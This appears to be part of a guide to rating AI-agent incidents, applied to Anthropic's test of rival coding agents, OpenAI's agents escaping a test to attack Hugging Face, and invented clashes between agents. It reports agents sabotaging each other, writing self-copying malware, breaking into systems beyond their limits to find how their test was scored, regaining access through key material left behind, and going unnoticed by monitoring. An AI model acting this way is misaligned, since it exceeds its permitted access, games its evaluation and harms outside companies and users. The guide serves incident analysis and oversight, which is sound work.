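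Someone who has only press reports can usually estimate the level and the spread, but should mark the other entries "unknown", because public incident databases contain almost none of the evidence needed to fill them in.

### Rival coding agents in a test

Anthropic told three agents to rewrite one application in different languages, and they sabotaged each other, but only on test machines. Nobody outside the experiment lost anything, so the level is 0.

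The potential level is more useful if it reflects what the same behaviour would do on a live service, rather than what this event could have done. It could not have hurt outsiders, because the agents worked on virtual machines and each run ended after four hours, but neither safeguard would normally protect a live service. In reasoning that Anthropic quotes, one of the agents weighed locking the others out against an endless fight that would make the live service unusable.

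Suppose the application earned $1 million an hour. If the agents fought for four hours and engineers then took a day to remove the self-copying malware, the outage would cost $28 million, which is level 2. The evidence supports each step, since many runs with the older models were still unresolved after four hours and the agents did write such malware. If the application earned $1,000 an hour, the outage would cost $28,000 and the potential severity would be level 1. Raters must therefore record the kind of service they assume. A rater who assumed a hospital would need some evidence that hospitals give several agents this much access to one machine.

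Truces ended 98% of Mythos 5's runs, which makes a long outage less likely with that model. They do not lower the potential level, because the level measures severity rather than likelihood.

The behaviour in real deployment that inspired the experiment needs its own rating, but without published details every entry would be "unknown".

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents mostly worked together against a company, so this was collusion more than conflict. The scale still works, because its levels measure harm.

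Nobody is known to have died or been injured, so the rating depends on financial losses and private data. The only published cost estimate is in Forlini (2026), *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*. OpenAI said it had spent 3 million GPU hours (hours of work by one AI processor) on its investigation. Three infrastructure experts valued this at $4 million to $15 million, with $7 million most likely. OpenAI may have diverted processors from its research budget instead of paying for more, but it would then have lost the research they were meant for.

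The range crosses the $10 million line between levels 1 and 2, and it leaves out Hugging Face's losses, which nobody has published. It also leaves out the cost to users, whom Hugging Face advised to replace their access tokens. If 100,000 users each spent half an hour on this, with each half hour valued at $30, the likeliest total would rise by $3 million to exactly $10 million. The rating is therefore "level 1 to 2".

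Constantin (2026) reports in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* that Hugging Face also asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power, and that OpenAI had not agreed by 27 July. Treating this demand as a measured loss would be a mistake, and would put the incident at level 3.

The harm to privacy seems small. According to the security company Elastic, Hugging Face reported that the only customer content the agents accessed was solutions to hacking challenges, in five datasets. OpenAI's technical report adds that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

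The report also describes how much worse the attack could have been. On 13 July, the agents changed one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and proposed merging a change into the main code. It was never merged, so nothing reached users. The agents were looking for clues about how their test was scored, so they had little reason to destroy customers' machines, as NotPetya did through a poisoned software update. A more credible outcome is that 10,000 companies would each have had to spend $10,000 checking their systems, for a total of $100 million. The potential level is therefore 3, and review of code changes was the only safeguard left.

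| Entry | Rival coding agents | Attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 0 | 1 to 2 |
| Potential level | 2 on a service earning $1 million an hour, safeguards unknown | 3, with one safeguard left |
| Spread | One operator, nobody outside | Hugging Face and accounts at other services; no essential service known |
| Control | The operator could stop it | No one yet had, until Hugging Face shut the agents out |
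| Reversibility | Full | Partial, because the agents copied private data |
| Confidence | Potential level estimated, the rest known | Hugging Face's losses unknown, potential level estimated |
| Who acted against whom | Each agent sabotaged the others | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face |
| Shared model or component | Yes, the same model | Yes, mostly one research model |
| Self-copying | Malware only | None reported |
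| Operators' knowledge | From the start | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July |

### Why the control mark matters more than the level

The attack on Hugging Face ranks with a broken booking platform on losses alone, but on 12 July the losses so far were a poor guide to what would happen the next day. In under 13 hours, the agents had gone from running code on one server to having administrator access across several groups of servers. They were still gaining access, and the only company that could switch them off did not know what they were doing.

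OpenAI had plenty of warning. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led its responders to the agents' first message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. OpenAI had not missed the board entirely, although outside accounts suggested it had, but the board's significance was not clear to the leaders responsible for incident response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several such signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

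Escalation could have helped by combining two sets of evidence. Hugging Face knew that agents were attacking it but not whose they were. It later found the network name of OpenAI's package store during its investigation. If a national cyber agency had received that clue on 13 July, it could have called OpenAI a week before OpenAI made the connection. That might have kept the agents from gaining administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems on 19 July.

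Read literally, however, the scale's first trigger would not have applied. It requires one agent to act against another, and an operator that cannot stop its agent. Hugging Face's servers were not an agent, and OpenAI could have stopped the attack had it known. A better wording would be *an agent is acting without permission on systems that its operator does not run, and its operator has not stopped it.* This would have covered the attack from its first hour, as well as an episode 46 days earlier, on 26 May, when agents in a separate OpenAI experiment used exposed passwords to set up a small program on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no link between the two events, but a call in May would have warned both companies about exposed passwords and agents that could reach the internet.

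### Two security agents and a shared login service

In this invented case, one firm runs software for hospitals and another processes card payments. Both use the same login service, and each has a security agent that is allowed to block accounts on it. The hospital firm's agent runs a routine check for weak passwords. The payment firm's agent mistakes the check for an attack and blocks the hospital firm's accounts. The hospital firm's agent treats this as an attack, and soon the two agents have disabled every administrator account. Hospital software and card payments fail in three countries for 60 hours.

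| Time | What people know | Level recorded | Potential level | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 2 | One country affected, no known deaths, losses of $5 million to $40 million | 2 (range 1 to 2) | 3, one safeguard left | No one yet has |
| Hour 12 | Three countries affected, two unconfirmed deaths, losses of $1 billion to $3 billion | 3 | 4, one safeguard left | No one yet has |
| End of day 3 | Service restored, 5 confirmed deaths and 9 under investigation, losses of $7 billion to $25 billion | 4 (range 3 to 4) | 4, one safeguard left | Operators stopped both agents at hour 14 |
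| Month 2 | 12 deaths, losses of $14 billion | 4 | 4, one safeguard left | Unchanged |

At hour 2, each firm reports an attack by an unknown intruder. Engineers have restored the login service twice, and each time something has disabled it again within a minute. They cannot yet prove that an agent is responsible, but both firms know that their agents are able to do this. That is enough to apply the trigger for agents that undo repairs to an essential service. The remaining safeguard is the hospitals' paper records. The recorded level is 2 because a provisional rating uses the highest estimate the evidence justifies.

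By hour 12, the losses alone put the event at level 3. At the higher estimate, the outage is costing $250 million an hour, and losses would pass $10 billion after hour 40. Engineers think the repair may take three days, so level 4 is plausible. Raters should record that the level "will rise to 4 if losses continue at this rate past hour 40", so that nobody can accuse them of hiding this possibility if the rating rises.

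The escalation helps at hour 14, when the national cyber agency, which has both firms' reports, notices that each firm's intruder is using the other firm's network addresses. The firms suspend their agents, and from then on repairs last. The control mark improves long before the harm stops, because engineers still need until hour 60 to confirm who the real administrators are and rebuild their accounts.

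The estimates at the end of day 3 are wide because some deaths need medical investigation and nobody knows how many missed purchases people will make later. The independent panel, which has 30 days, confirms level 4 as an estimate. The final count in month 2 is 12 deaths (level 3) and $14 billion in losses (level 4). The overall level is the higher of the two, so it is 4.

The $14 billion in losses determines the level in this case, and some readers may object because 12 people also died. At the scale's rate of $10 million per death, the deaths would add $120 million, which is too little to change the level.

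The level is also uncertain, because a loss 29% below the estimate would be under $10 billion and the headline level would then be 3. Estimates of Spain's losses from the Iberian blackout differed by a factor of four, so an error of 29% is quite possible. The final entry should therefore read "level 4, loss estimated".

The record should also state that the firms lost $60 million and that people and companies outside the dispute bore the rest of the losses. It should include the smallest of the three countries' loss of $2 billion, because that is 1.7% of the country's annual output of $120 billion, above the 1% threshold for mentioning it.

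The potential level stays at 4 even with hindsight. If the outage had lasted another week and continued to do harm at the same average rate, it would have caused about 46 deaths and $53 billion in losses, which is still well within level 4.

### Forty small clashes with one cause

Suppose a popular program for running AI agents has a flaw that makes them treat unfamiliar agents as intruders. Over five months, the flaw causes 40 separate clashes at unrelated companies, each costing $5 million and hurting nobody. Each clash is at level 1, but together they cost $200 million, so the group is at level 3.

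Because of the grouping rule, the flaw ranks at the same level as a single disaster that cost $200 million. Without the rule, the record would show 40 minor events, and an investigator who looked only at level 3 and above would miss them.

The rule's six-month limit also affects the rating. If the same 40 clashes were spread evenly over 20 months, a six-month period would contain 12 of them, costing $60 million. The group would then be at level 2, although the flaw had done just as much damage. The record should therefore also give the flaw's total cost to date.

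People may also disagree about what counts as one cause. Clashes that cost $5 million each reach level 3 only if at least 20 of them share a cause. If the program's maker attributed 14, 13 and 13 of the 40 clashes to three different flaws, each group would be at level 2. The panel can test this claim by asking whether one repair would have prevented all 40. If so, the clashes have one cause.

The trigger for repeated flaws takes effect much earlier than the combined rating, after the third clash, when losses total $15 million. If a warning then led every user to repair the program, it would prevent the other 37 clashes and $185 million in losses.

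California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 and alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was one of at least 80 cyber incidents (California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026)). The fact that one company ran the agents is not enough evidence to group all 80, just as the involvement of the same popular model is not enough to group conflicts. Some of the incidents may share a specific flaw, such as the weakness in the package store, but others may have only the company in common.

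The state says that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about these incidents. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company has published detailed technical and independent reports and that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge (quoted in Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The cases should be entered as "possibly linked" until someone outside OpenAI can compare them. Any penalty a court imposes would be a consequence of the incidents and should not count as harm from them.

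### Common mistakes and their signs

Raters often let intent affect the level. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's staff stressed that the agents had done something the company "did not intend", while California, in its lawsuit, calls some of the models' behaviour malicious. Either description could be accurate, but the losses would be the same. If words like "accidental" or "malicious" appear in the reasons for a level, the rater should delete them and check whether the level still follows. Intent belongs in the entry on who acted against whom, though the evidence for it may be weak. Ezell and colleagues warn that an agent's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its decision.

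A registry can also record one event twice if two operators report it. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by an unknown attacker on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape on 21 July. A registry that received both reports could easily have logged them as separate incidents, a cyberattack and a failed test. The companies recognised the connection because Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen passwords that OpenAI found, and because the same outside account appeared in both investigations. Shared accounts, addresses or passwords and overlapping dates suggest that two reports describe the same event. In the invented login case, the two reports would look even less alike, because each firm would describe itself as the victim.

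An early rating can stay in place long after the evidence has changed. UpGuard's *Hugging Face data breach* (2026) rated the breach "high" and listed its source as unknown, which was reasonable on 20 July but out of date a day later. In late August, METR's investigation showed that about 700 agents had taken part, when earlier accounts had suggested one or two (Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026)). A rating is probably out of date if it is undated or predates the latest major report. Hugging Face handled updates to its own account fairly well. It published a detailed reconstruction on 27 July, later corrected the reported length of the attack, and on 30 July corrected its account of which outside groups were involved, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

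Raters may also blame AI on weak evidence. Fast, repetitive actions at three in the morning could come from an AI agent or an ordinary script. A message signed by an agent proves little, because anyone can sign a message. A record that names an AI system without citing a log, an account or a statement from its operator is a warning sign. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows restraint. It attributed the attack to AI agents after an analysis of more than 17,000 recorded events, but said that the company did not know which model the agents used. It suggested that the model might be a hosted one with its safeguards bypassed or one that anyone could download, and both guesses turned out to be wrong.

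The worst mistake may be to treat a contained event as harmless. In early July, OpenAI cleaned up its compromised package store, but agents were soon leaving each other messages there again. Some of these agents ran on a research model that had been in training while the first message board and internet access were available, so cleaning the store would not have removed anything the model had learned from them. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in the store's files and used it to regain administrator access.

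Raters who make this mistake usually close the report once the service is running again. Before closing a report, a rater should ask what the agents copied or left behind, and whether the next agent could use any of it.
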